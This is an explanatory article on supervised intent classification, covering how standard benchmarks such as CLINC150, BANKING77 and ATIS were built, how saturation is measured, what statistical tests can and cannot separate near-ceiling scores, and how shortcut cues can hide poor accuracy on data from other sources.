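# How benchmark saturation can hide weak out-of-distribution generalisation in supervised text classifiers

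## How text classifiers are trained, tested and given their benchmarks

Text classification is the task of assigning a piece of text to one category from a fixed list. Spam filters do this, as do programs that try to tell AI-written essays from human ones or to catch malicious instructions to a chatbot. Voice assistants and customer-service chatbots usually use it to identify the purpose, or *intent*, of a message, which is called intent classification. For example, the intent of "wake me up at nine am on friday" is to set an alarm. The assistant's next action depends on this classification, so an error tends to make the later steps wrong too.

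Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are public datasets of texts labelled with the correct categories. On several of the best-known intent benchmarks, the leading models score so close together near the top of the scale that the scores no longer distinguish them, which is called benchmark saturation. A classifier with a near-perfect score can still lose many points on texts from other sources that express the same intents, because the benchmark score only measures performance on texts that particular people wrote and selected in a particular way. How developers train and test classifiers, and where the benchmark texts come from, help explain this gap.

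### From labelled examples to a classifier

Researchers usually treat intent detection as supervised classification, according to *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Developers supply labelled examples, each a message paired with its correct intent, and the program adjusts itself to reproduce the labels, so nobody writes a rule for what counts as setting an alarm. Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019) give examples from their own dataset in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*. "Wake me up at nine am on friday" is labelled as setting an alarm, "cancel my seven am alarm" as removing one, and "what alarms i have set" as asking about them. The message that sets an alarm is the only one that doesn't mention alarms, so searching for keywords would not work well.

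By 2020 the standard starting point was a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in large amounts of ordinary text, a task that needs no human labels. To turn it into an intent classifier, a developer adds a small classification layer on top and continues training on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, did this with the large version of BERT, which has 340 million adjustable parameters and represents each word or marker as 1,024 numbers. They passed the new layer the numbers for a special marker that stands for the whole message.

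The arithmetic of that layer is simple. Call the encoder's list of numbers *h*. For each intent *k* the layer holds a list of weights *w_k* and a constant *b_k*, and it computes a score *s_k* = *w_k* · *h* + *b_k*. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*k* | message) = exp(*s_k*) / Σ_*j* exp(*s_j*)

Suppose the three alarm intents receive scores of 4, 1 and 1. Their probabilities are then about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, and the classifier picks the first. During fine-tuning, each training message produces a penalty of −log *p*(correct intent | message), and the training procedure changes the parameters of both the encoder and the new layer to reduce the average penalty. Casanueva and colleagues made five passes through their full training sets.

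An ordinary classifier's probabilities always add up to one over the listed intents, so it will choose one of them however strange the message is. The penalty in training depends only on how high a probability the classifier gives the right label. If nearly all the "set alarm" examples mentioned a clock time, relying on clock times would reduce the penalty, whether or not clock times have anything to do with what the label means.

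### Testing on held-out items

A program that memorised its training messages would get all of them right and be useless on anything new. Developers therefore hold back part of the labelled data for testing. In the studies that Weld and colleagues surveyed, researchers usually trained on 80% of the items and tested on the rest, though some used cross-validation instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, drew a random subset of 11,036 messages and ran ten rounds, each time training on nine tenths and testing on the remaining tenth. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the classifier's choice matches the label.

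*In-distribution accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on test items that come from the same source as the training items and were produced by the same procedure. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is its accuracy on items that have the same set of labels but come from another source or procedure. For instance, a developer might train a classifier on alarm requests that paid writers made up, and test it on alarm requests from the logs of a working assistant.

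### What can differ between two sources

Two probabilities describe a source of labelled messages. *P*(*x*) is how often message *x* appears, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is how likely label *y* is to be correct for it. Either can differ between sources.

A *covariate shift* is a change in *P*(*x*) while *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. People word their messages differently, but any given message still means what it did. *Redwood* (Larson and Leach, 2022) matched intents across 13 datasets and printed a few messages for each match. Its alarm requests include "set a wake up call for 10 am" from one dataset, "can you set a warning alarm for 7pm" from another, and "i need you to set alarm for me" from a third. All three clearly belong under the same label. However, all six alarm samples from the first two datasets name a time or a date, while only one of the three from the last does. Nine messages are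 far too few to characterise the datasets, but they illustrate how *P*(*x*) can differ between them.

In a *concept shift*, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same message has a different correct label. Liu and colleagues give the example "play space invaders please", which might refer to a song or to a game. If annotators label such requests as music in one dataset and as games in another, a classifier that has learned the first rule will be wrong under the second. Differences in how broadly intents are defined have the same effect. Larson and Leach describe a broad banking intent that covers both balance enquiries and transfers, and a dataset that separates the two, so the correct label for "i need to transfer $200 to checking" depends on which set of intents is used. Annotators can also disagree within a single project. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected live chatbot messages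 for *HINT3*, and domain experts had to settle conflicts between annotators, many of which came from unclear criteria for an intent. The message alone does not contain the information needed to choose the correct label, so errors of this kind are not evidence that a classifier fails to understand language.

Third, the purpose of the message may not be on the list. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call these messages *out-of-scope*, such as "how are my sports teams doing" sent to an assistant with no intent for sports. The correct response is to reject the message. Since softmax always spreads its probability over the list, rejection needs an extra mechanism, such as a "none of these" category or a rule that discards any choice whose probability falls below a threshold.

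The literature uses "out-of-distribution" both for messages from a new source that have a listed intent and for messages whose intent is unlisted. Larson and colleagues point out that earlier work on "out-of-distribution detection" took its test items from other datasets or from categories left out of training, which makes it a matter of spotting unlisted classes. A classifier may be good at recognising a reworded alarm request, rather than mistaking it for a calendar request, and still treat a question about sport as though the assistant could answer it. The reverse is also possible. A message can also be unusual in style without being out of scope, or out of scope without being unusual in style. Larson and colleagues gathered their out-of-scope messages with the same crowdsourcing methods as the rest, so the sports question closely resembles the in-scope messages in style, while an alarm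 request full of slang and misspellings may look like nothing in the training data and still be in scope. "Out-of-distribution" is best kept for listed intents from another source, and "out-of-scope" for unlisted ones.

### How the standard intent datasets came about

Most differences between sources come from how people made the datasets. A dataset's *construction method* consists of four choices: who writes the texts, what instructions the writers get, which texts the makers keep, and who decides the labels. The six datasets below are common in work on intent classification, and they differ on all four choices.

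| Dataset | Date | Intents | Source of the texts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Early 1990s | 21 or 26 (counts differ) | Participants speaking to an air-travel system to solve set problems | 5,871 |
| SNIPS | 2018 | 7 | Crowd workers writing to a given intent and given details | 15,884 (14,484 in the usual split) |
| CLINC150 | 2019 | 150 | Crowd workers responding to topics and scenarios, and rephrasing | 23,700, of which 1,200 out-of-scope |
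| HWU64 | 2019 | 64 | Crowd workers answering questions about a home robot | 25,716 |
| BANKING77 | 2020 | 77 | Customer-service queries, writers unspecified | 13,083 |
| MASSIVE | 2022 | 60 | Professional translations of an English dataset | 19,521 in each of 51 languages |

ATIS differs from the other datasets because its participants were talking to a machine to get something from it. They tried to solve hypothetical travel problems with a partly or fully automated system, according to ISLRN's *ATIS* (2021), a catalogue entry for a translated version of the data. Princeton University lists only 137 subjects for ATIS-3, one of the collections behind the benchmark, and over 7,300 utterances, an average of more than 50 per subject. For HWU64, Liu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to type what they would say to a robot that did not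 exist yet. Casanueva and colleagues describe the BANKING77 texts as customer-service queries but do not identify who wrote them. These texts average 12 words, compared with 8 in CLINC150 and 7 in HWU64.

HWU64 and MASSIVE also share source text. For *SLURP*, Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues (2020) added speech recordings to the text collection first released as HWU64. For *MASSIVE*, FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) then had the SLURP sentences translated or adapted into 50 further languages. Good scores on both HWU64 and MASSIVE are therefore not independent evidence.

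The SLURP collection used 200 prompts, including one about how you would ask to set an alarm. Bastianelli and colleagues designed the prompts to avoid lexical priming, the tendency of writers to reuse the words in front of them. Probably no prompt can avoid it entirely. For example, Liu and colleagues quote a question about how you would tell your digital assistant to "schedule a meeting", and the sample answer begins with "Schedule".

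The SNIPS instructions were tighter still. Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) explain in *Snips Voice Platform* that each worker received an intent, such as switching on the lights, and the details to include, such as the bedroom, and had to write a sentence like "I want lights in the bedroom right now!" The task page rejected sentences that lacked the required details. For CLINC150, Larson and colleagues started more loosely, asking workers for questions and commands on a general topic. They sorted the results into intents by hand, then used rephrasing and scenario tasks to collect more examples of each intent.

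Every project discarded some of what it collected. Larson and colleagues replaced duplicates, put all text in lower case and removed punctuation at the end of sentences. FitzGerald and colleagues had three workers judge each translated sentence for spelling, naturalness and fit with the intent. SNIPS had the most extensive checks. At least two of three further workers had to approve each sentence. Coucke and colleagues then repeatedly trained their own language-understanding system on two thirds of the data and had it predict the remaining third. They used a majority vote of the predictions to repair missing details and filter out sentences whose intent seemed wrong. This filtering removes real mistakes, such as a request to turn the lights off labelled as a request to turn them on. It may also remove correct but unusual sentences that the system could not classify, which would make the finished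 dataset somewhat easier for classifiers than what the workers wrote.

In SNIPS and most of HWU64, workers wrote text to fit an intent they had been given, so the label came first. Liu and colleagues saw no need for a separate round of intent labelling and corrected only the answers that didn't fit, such as "PDA what is my next event?" from a worker asked to delete a calendar event. MASSIVE took its labels from SLURP. In ATIS, people spoke first and researchers labelled the intents afterwards, which is also the order in a working assistant. A single intent covered 75% of the utterances, and Weld and colleagues cite a later check that found 2.5% of the intent labels to be wrong.

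### Why a random split keeps the construction method fixed

All four choices come before a developer shuffles the dataset and splits it. Each item has the same chance of landing in the test set, so the test items come from the same pool of writers and went through the same prompts, filters and labelling rules as the training items. The two sets differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose the wording of a prompt led 90% of workers to mention a clock time when asking for an alarm. Roughly 90% of the alarm requests in each set will then mention one, so a classifier that relies on clock times will do about as well on the test set as on the training set. Any unusual sentence that the SNIPS filter discarded is also missing from the test set.

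A purely random split may put items written by the same person in both the training and test data. Larson and colleagues worried that this would make the two sets unrealistically similar, so for CLINC150 they put all of a worker's in-scope queries on one side of the split and divided the out-of-scope queries by prompt. This is an improvement, but the workers on both sides still did the same kinds of task for the same employer. The ATIS-3 test sets likewise came from data that the collection sites had pooled.

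For one portion of MASSIVE, FitzGerald and colleagues had professional annotators paraphrase a random sample of the English sentences before translation. This changed both the writers and the instructions but kept the same list of intents. The paraphrases contained 49% more details, such as times and places, than the original sentences.

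## What near-ceiling scores on intent benchmarks show

When Larson and colleagues released CLINC150 in 2019, BERT already classified at least 96% of the in-scope messages correctly. The best recorded score since then is 98.45%, which means about 70 mistakes on the 4,500 in-scope test messages, down from at most 180. The leading systems are now within a few tenths of a point of each other, and gaps that small may not show which classifier is better. The scores also don't measure how well the classifiers would do on messages from another source.

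### Two definitions of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, and a better model might still score clearly higher.

They turn this into an index using the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of test items *n*:

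SE = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α ], with α = 0.5

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Index = exp(−*R*²)

SE is a standard error, roughly the size of the gap that could arise by chance from the choice of test items. If the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with SE, the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 text benchmarks for language models that they examined, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Older benchmarks tended to have a higher index, though not by a statistically significant amount. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data.

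The exponent α is unusual. The textbook formula divides by *n* itself (α = 1), but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that the largest benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. This choice matters a great deal for intent benchmarks. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) lists the leading fine-tuned systems on CLINC150 and BANKING77, and the table below applies the index to the top five on each. The MASSIVE row uses the five best of 41 models that were not trained on the task.

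| Benchmark | Best | Fifth | Test items | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, fine-tuned | 98.45% | 97.80% | 4,500 | 0.93 | 0.006 |
| BANKING77, fine-tuned | 94.94% | 94.12% | 3,080 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| MASSIVE, no training | 71.8% | 68.6% | 500 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

All three benchmarks are very highly saturated with α = 0.5, but none is with α = 1, which moves CLINC150 to the lowest of the five categories. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two settings on their own 60 benchmarks, the rankings were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for judging how saturated any one of them is. Their finding that larger test sets are less saturated is also partly a result of how the index is defined, since a larger *n* lowers it even if the scores stay the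 same.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, use a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated if more than half of the tested models exceed 80% accuracy. They tested 41 models with downloadable parameters, the largest with 9 billion. Each model received a list of intents and a message but no labelled examples (the zero-shot setting). On SNIPS, 32 of the 41 models exceeded 80%.

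Some of those 32 models did badly on other benchmarks. BLOOM-7B, a language model from 2022, scored 91.4% on SNIPS and 25.0% on MASSIVE. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 85.2% and 23.4%. The gap is probably because SNIPS is a much easier test, with seven well-separated intents compared with 60 in MASSIVE. It isn't a failure to generalise from one dataset to another, as nobody had trained these models on SNIPS.

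The same rule counts CLINC150 and BANKING77 as unsaturated, since only 3 of the 41 models passed 80% on CLINC150 and none did on BANKING77. These low counts reflect the models tested more than the difficulty of the benchmarks. Rodrigues and Vas (2026, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*) trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs, and it got 90.7% of CLINC150's in-scope messages right. The BANKING77 count also went out of date quickly. Rafe and Das (2026, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*) tested eight "decision models", which give a probability for each listed option without writing any text. Six passed 80% on BANKING77, although the training data for two of the six included that dataset.

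The two definitions differ most clearly on MASSIVE. None of the 41 models reached 80%, so the benchmark is far from saturated by the 80% rule. Yet Ganesh and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of its top five models, which looks like what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The 80% rule measures how easy a benchmark is for a particular group of models, while the index measures whether it can separate the best ones. The index is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a benchmark no longer helps them choose a classifier.

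### The records, and an audit of one

The highest full-test scores in the DeepOpen report come from earlier systems. TOATOD-small, a 2023 system that adds small trainable modules to a language model, leads on CLINC150 with 98.45%, and SPACE-3, a model pretrained on dialogues, leads on BANKING77 with 94.94%. Song and colleagues' own systems came second on CLINC150 with 98.02% and fifth on BANKING77 with 94.12%. The researchers took the other scores from earlier results and did not rerun those systems under common conditions.

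Some reported scores are higher, but they come from smaller tests and don't displace the full-test records. Rafe and Das fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a successor to BERT, and measured 95.0% on BANKING77. They used only 616 of the 3,080 test queries, eight for each intent, so the 95% sampling interval runs from about 93.2% to 96.7%. *RuleChef* (2026) reports over 98% for a language model given only a prompt, but its test set was 200 queries from 25 of the 77 intents, and removing two thirds of the possible answers makes the task much easier.

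The DeepOpen report is most useful for its audit of its own BANKING77 result. Song and colleagues started from a classifier that they had already trained and continued training it with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours parameter settings where small changes do little harm. They ran this three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. They also continued training without the method, using the same three seeds, as a control. Under identical test conditions the results were:

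| Classifier | Correct out of 3,080 |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,895 |
| Control, three seeds | 2,895, 2,894, 2,892 |
| Sharpness-aware, three seeds | 2,899, 2,896, 2,894 |

The headline score of 94.12% comes from the run with 2,899 correct answers, which Song and colleagues openly state they chose after seeing the test scores. Choosing the best of several runs biases the result upward even if all the runs are equally good. With three runs and normally distributed noise, the best is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The three sharpness-aware runs average 94.04%, which is 0.04 points above the starting point, or a little over one query. The 95% interval for that difference is −0.23 to +0.32 points, equivalent to seven queries lost to ten gained, so the method may have helped slightly or done nothing.

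Song and colleagues also found that the score depends on how the program is run. With the same parameters and test data, the starting classifier got 2,898 answers right in their archived record, 2,897 when they reran the original script, and 2,895 when they evaluated it at higher numerical precision. This three-query spread is nearly as large as the best seed's four-query lead.

Training from scratch can introduce much more variation. Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model ten times in each of several configurations. For the five standard configurations on unaltered text, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.37 to 0.98 points on BANKING77 and 0.58 to 1.25 on CLINC150. They used F1, which combines precision and recall, rather than accuracy. Their average scores were only 83 to 91, so systems near the record probably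 vary less. Even so, the gap between first and second place on CLINC150 is only 0.43 points, so a single run of each system is weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

### How many messages separate two scores

A test set is also only a sample. If its messages are a random draw from all those that the same procedure could have produced, an accuracy *s* on *n* messages has a 95% interval of roughly

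*s* ± 1.96 √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

A score of 98% on CLINC150's 4,500 messages has a margin of error of 0.41 points, or about 18 messages, either way, so the range is 97.6% to 98.4%. This range accounts only for chance in which messages of the same kind were drawn. A test set ten times larger would make the range about a third as wide, but it still wouldn't measure how well the classifier handles messages from another source.

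The two best CLINC150 scores, 98.45% and 98.02%, differ by about 19 messages out of 4,500. (No whole number of correct answers out of 4,500 rounds to 98.45%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error for their difference is 0.54 points, or about 24 messages, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

But the scores are not independent, because both systems answered the same messages, most of which are easy for every classifier and some of which are hard for every classifier. Messages that both systems got right or both got wrong don't help to tell the two apart, so McNemar's test, which both Ganesh and colleagues and Rodrigues and Vas use, ignores them. It counts the messages that only the first system got right, *b*, and those that only the second got right, *c*. The estimated difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)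 / *n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*. A given difference between *b* and *c* is therefore stronger evidence that one system is more accurate when *b* + *c* is smaller.

Song and colleagues' final CLINC150 system combines the probabilities of four classifiers, and it got 12 more messages right than the best single component they compared it with. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval from 15 messages worse to 39 better. Their paired interval runs from 3 to 21 messages better, which excludes zero, so a 12-message gain near the ceiling can be detectable. However, the paired interval doesn't account for the research that led to this combination, during which summaries of earlier test results were available.

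By the same calculation, the 19-message gap between the top two systems would be significant at the usual 5% level if one system was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 94 messages. The systems made roughly 70 and 89 errors, so both would have to be wrong on at least 33 of the same messages. That is quite plausible for two strong classifiers, but checking it requires both systems' answers to every message, which the two percentages don't provide.

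### ATIS and the ceiling set by the labels

The same thing happened much earlier with ATIS, the air-travel dataset from the early 1990s. Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck published *What Is Left to Be Understood in ATIS?* in 2010, followed by Béchet and Raymond's *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper for Benchmarking Spoken Language Understanding Models?* in 2018 and Niu and Penn's *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems* in 2019. Even so, Weld and colleagues found that ATIS and SNIPS were still the two most regularly used datasets in their field. They suggested that with gains so small it was perhaps "time to recast the measures of success".

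Rodrigues and Vas recently compared their word-count classifier with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on all 893 ATIS test messages. The word-count classifier scored 95.2% and RoBERTa 95.9%, a difference of about six messages, and their intervals overlap heavily. About 71% of the test messages have the intent "flight", so a program that always gave that answer would score about 71%. On macro-F1, which gives every intent equal weight, the word-count classifier scored higher, at 68.0 against 63.1. Accuracy depends mostly on the common intents, so it hides how poorly both classifiers handle the rare ones.

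Errors in the labels also limit how high a classifier can score without repeating them. If a share ε of the test labels is wrong, a classifier that always chose the correct intent would score 1 − ε. Weld and colleagues cite a 2.5% error rate for ATIS. If that rate holds in the test set, about 22 of the 893 labels are wrong and a perfect classifier would score 97.5%. To score higher, a classifier would have to repeat some of the mistakes, which it can learn to do if the same annotators made the same mistakes in the training data.

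If a fraction ε of the test labels are wrong, a classifier's score can differ from its true accuracy by up to ε in either direction, because the two can differ only on mislabelled items. With 2% of labels wrong, a classifier that scores 98% could be right on anywhere from 96% to 100% of messages. So if two classifiers score 0.4 points apart, the one with the higher score may be less accurate. A larger test set with the same error rate doesn't fix this, because it has proportionally more wrong labels.

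Overlapping intents have a similar effect even when no label is plainly wrong. If careful annotators would split 60 to 40 between two intents for some kind of message, no classifier's expected accuracy on those messages can exceed 60%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes the intents of BANKING77 as partly overlapping. Jev, a commercial decision model, scored 79.7% on BANKING77 and 92.1% on CLINC150's in-scope messages, without labelled examples for either. On MASSIVE, Ganesh and colleagues found that confusing "play music" with "music query" was the most common error for 21 of their 41 models. These models came from many developers, so the likely cause is the list of intents.

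Labelled examples help with this problem. In Rafe and Das's tests on BANKING77, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 82.1% without training on the task. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, scored 93.7% after training on the dataset's labels, using sentence representations from a small encoder. Much of this 12-point lead probably comes from learning how the BANKING77 annotators separated similar intents, rather than from a better understanding of banking queries. Rodrigues and Vas found a similar effect on ATIS, which has compound intents such as "flight+airfare". Without training on the task, Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave plausible combinations that were not on the official list, which accounts for part of its 11.8-point deficit to RoBERTa.

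Nobody knows the exact ceiling for scores on BANKING77. The best system scores 94.94%, which means it gets 156 queries wrong, but an unknown share of these may have wrong or arguable labels. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. This is practical, but it means that the index alone cannot show whether classifiers have reached the ceiling or stalled below it.

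### What follows from saturation

A saturated benchmark is less able to distinguish between classifiers. A developer choosing between two that score 98.0% and 98.4% on CLINC150 learns very little from the difference, and would do better to compare their cost or test them on messages from the intended users. The benchmark can still reveal some differences, since a paired test can detect a gain of a dozen more correctly classified messages.

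Near-ceiling scores do not imply that the classifiers generalise badly. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of some ability and the top models have mastered that ability, their scores should converge near the ceiling. But classifiers that all relied on clock times to spot alarm requests could also score near the ceiling, so evidence about generalisation has to come from other data. Shortcuts like this could also raise scores on an unsaturated benchmark such as BANKING77, where top scores are further below the ceiling than on CLINC150.

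Even within one benchmark, a high average can hide a complete failure on part of the task. CLINC150 has an average of 30 test messages for each of its 150 intents, so a classifier that misclassified every message for three intents and got the rest right would still score 98.0%. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied this unevenness in 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped the questions by how similarly a model responded to them, measured how evenly its performance was spread over the groups, and then removed questions from over-represented groups. Overall accuracy often changed significantly on the benchmarks with uneven performance, but stayed about the same on those with even performance.

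On the intent classification benchmark CLINC150, Rodrigues and Vas's word-count classifier and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar in-scope accuracy, at 90.7% and 89.2%. The word-count classifier recognised 36.4% of the 1,000 out-of-scope test messages, compared with 85.6% for Claude Haiku. The CLINC150 records count only in-scope messages, and by that measure the word-count classifier is slightly ahead.

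## Why a high test score leaves accuracy on other data open

The margin of error around a benchmark score applies only to messages from the same source as the benchmark. Simple arithmetic shows how much accuracy a classifier could lose on messages from other sources, where two classifiers with identical benchmark scores can differ by 38 points.

### What the score estimates

Let *P* be the distribution that the training and test messages came from, and *Q* another source with the same list of intents. A classifier's error on *P*, err_*P*, is the probability that it chooses the wrong intent for a random message from *P*. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers count errors on a test set instead. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes the test error as a proxy for err_*P* and notes that nearly all empirical work in machine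 learning depends on this substitution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the test result a guarantee, or contract, about average performance on future data from *P*.

The guarantee requires that the test messages are a random sample from *P* and that nobody used them to choose the classifier. It holds regardless of how the classifier reaches its answers, so the test would give a valid estimate of error on *P* for both a keyword rule and a program that understood English perfectly. The test would not give a valid estimate of either classifier's error on *Q*.

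### How far the error can grow

Suppose that *Q* differs from *P* only by covariate shift, so every message keeps its correct intent and only the frequencies change. Let *W* be the largest value of *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) over all messages *x*. If *W* is 3, no message is more than three times as common in *Q* as in *P*. Summing over the messages that the classifier gets wrong,

err_*Q* = Σ *Q*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · [*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)] ≤ *W* · Σ *P*(*x*) = *W* · err_*P*

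In the worst case, every message the classifier gets wrong is *W* times as common in *Q* as in *P*, so the error on *Q* is at most *W* times the error on *P*. With an error of 2% on *P* and a *W* of 3, the error on *Q* is at most 6%. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) prove the same inequality for continuous distributions in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*.

The bound is uninformative once *W* · err_*P* reaches 1, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. For a classifier with a 2% error, that happens at a *W* of 50. The bound is also uninformative if *Q* contains messages that never occur in *P*, since *W* is then infinite. Theorists often assume that *W* is finite, but *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that this may not hold in practice. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes incomplete coverage of the new distribution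 as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Text is an obvious example, because most sentences longer than a few words occur in only one dataset.

One way around this is to compute *W* for groups of messages, such as those with and without a certain word. The bound then holds only if the classifier's error rate within each group is the same in *P* and *Q*. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where the test data come from a region of inputs that training never covered, from *correlation shift*, where a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses. Grouping can make *W* finite for a correlation shift, but it provides no information about a region that *P* leaves out.

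Another simple bound avoids the ratio. It is the sum of err_*P* and the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between *P* and *Q* in the probability of any one set of messages. This bound stays finite even when *W* doesn't. However, *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) describes it as over-pessimistic, because it assumes the classifier might get any possible set of messages wrong, and real classifiers are limited in which sets they could get wrong.

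### Two classifiers that tie at 98%

Suppose an assistant has only two intents, setting an alarm and asking about existing alarms. In *P*, paid writers nearly always used the word "set" when they wanted an alarm ("set an alarm for seven") and left it out when asking about one ("what alarms do i have"). Guessing the intent from whether a message contains "set" is therefore correct for 98% of messages. The exceptions are messages such as "wake me at seven" and "is my alarm set for seven". In *Q*, which comes from real users, such messages are much more common, and the same guess is correct only 60% of the time.

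Classifier A relies only on whether a message contains the word "set". Classifier B relies on the message's meaning and misclassifies 2% of messages, whether or not the word matches the intent.

| Messages | Share of *P* | Share of *Q* | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word agrees with intent | 98% | 60% | 100% | 98% |
| Word disagrees with intent | 2% | 40% | 0% | 98% |
| All of *P* | 100% | – | 98% | 98% |
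| All of *Q* | – | 100% | 60% | 98% |

Messages where the word disagrees are 40/2 = 20 times as common in *Q*, and the rest are 60/98 = 0.61 times as common, so *W* is 20. The upper bound on error on *Q* is therefore 20 × 2% = 40%, which equals A's error there. The total variation distance is 38 points, so the other bound is also 40%. B has the same error on *P* and therefore the same bounds, but its accuracy does not drop on *Q*.

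This is a covariate shift, because a given message, such as "wake me at seven", has the same label in both sources. The share of messages containing "set" that request an alarm differs between the sources. This difference affects A, which uses only that word, but not a classifier that uses the whole message.

A larger test set from *P* would not separate A and B, since both would still score 98%, but they would make different mistakes. In about 90 of 4,500 test messages, the word "set" would not match the intent. A would get none of these right, while B would get about 88. A developer who suspected the word could therefore find the problem with the existing test set by scoring those 90 messages separately. This check would be impossible if the word matched the intent in every message from *P*.

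Classifiers between A and B are also possible. A and B choose different intents for 3.92% of the messages in *P*, and each is right on exactly half of those. Suppose a classifier used both the word and the meaning, and followed the word in some fraction *t* of these conflicts. If its choice of which to follow didn't depend on which was right, it would score 98% on *P* whatever the value of *t*. Its accuracy on *Q* would be (98 − 38*t*)%, which is 79% if it followed each half the time.

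A score can also be higher on data from a new source. If the word matched the intent in 99.5% of the messages in *Q*, A would score 99.5% and beat B.

### Why training may settle on the cue

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define *shortcuts* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three ways the construction of a dataset can create shortcuts: features that the label itself generates, confounding, and selection bias. All three could easily occur in an intent dataset. A worker asked to write a request for the intent "set alarm" may copy the word "set", so the label produces the cue. If workers in one country wrote most of the alarm requests, their dialect would correlate with the intent.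 A filter that discarded unusual requests could leave mostly those that contain "set".

Once the cue is in the data, ordinary training tends to make the classifier use it, because doing so lowers the average penalty. Before training, a classifier that gives both intents a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If it learns only the cue, which is a single word, and gives 98% to the intent that the cue suggests, the average penalty falls by about 86%, to 0.10.

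Learning the cue also weakens the pressure to learn anything else. With the usual loss, each training message pushes up the score of its correct intent with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier already gives that intent. The average strength is 0.5 at the start and about 0.04 once the classifier has learned the cue. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give this as the reason ordinary classifiers rely too heavily on such cues. Once the classifier fits most examples confidently, the loss on them flattens out and little signal remains to make it learn the features that matter. It may then memorise the exceptions, which lowers the training loss without helping on new messages.

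On CivilComments, a benchmark of online comments, a text classifier that Li and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had 90.6% in-distribution accuracy, but only 53.3% on the group of comments where it did worst. They trained it from scratch, so a pretrained encoder might do better.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small neural network can learn a shortcut instead of the real rule. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two values are the same or different, so neither value predicts it alone. The third value is a cue that usually equals the label. A two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network after each small batch of examples, learns the cue first and exponentially fast, which then hinders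 learning of the real rule. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue is right and to 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when there is enough training data to learn the real rule if the cue were absent.

The full proof applies only if the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer, so it doesn't cover a fixed 2%. The result that the network learns the cue first does hold for a fixed share. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the real rule, without forgetting the cue.

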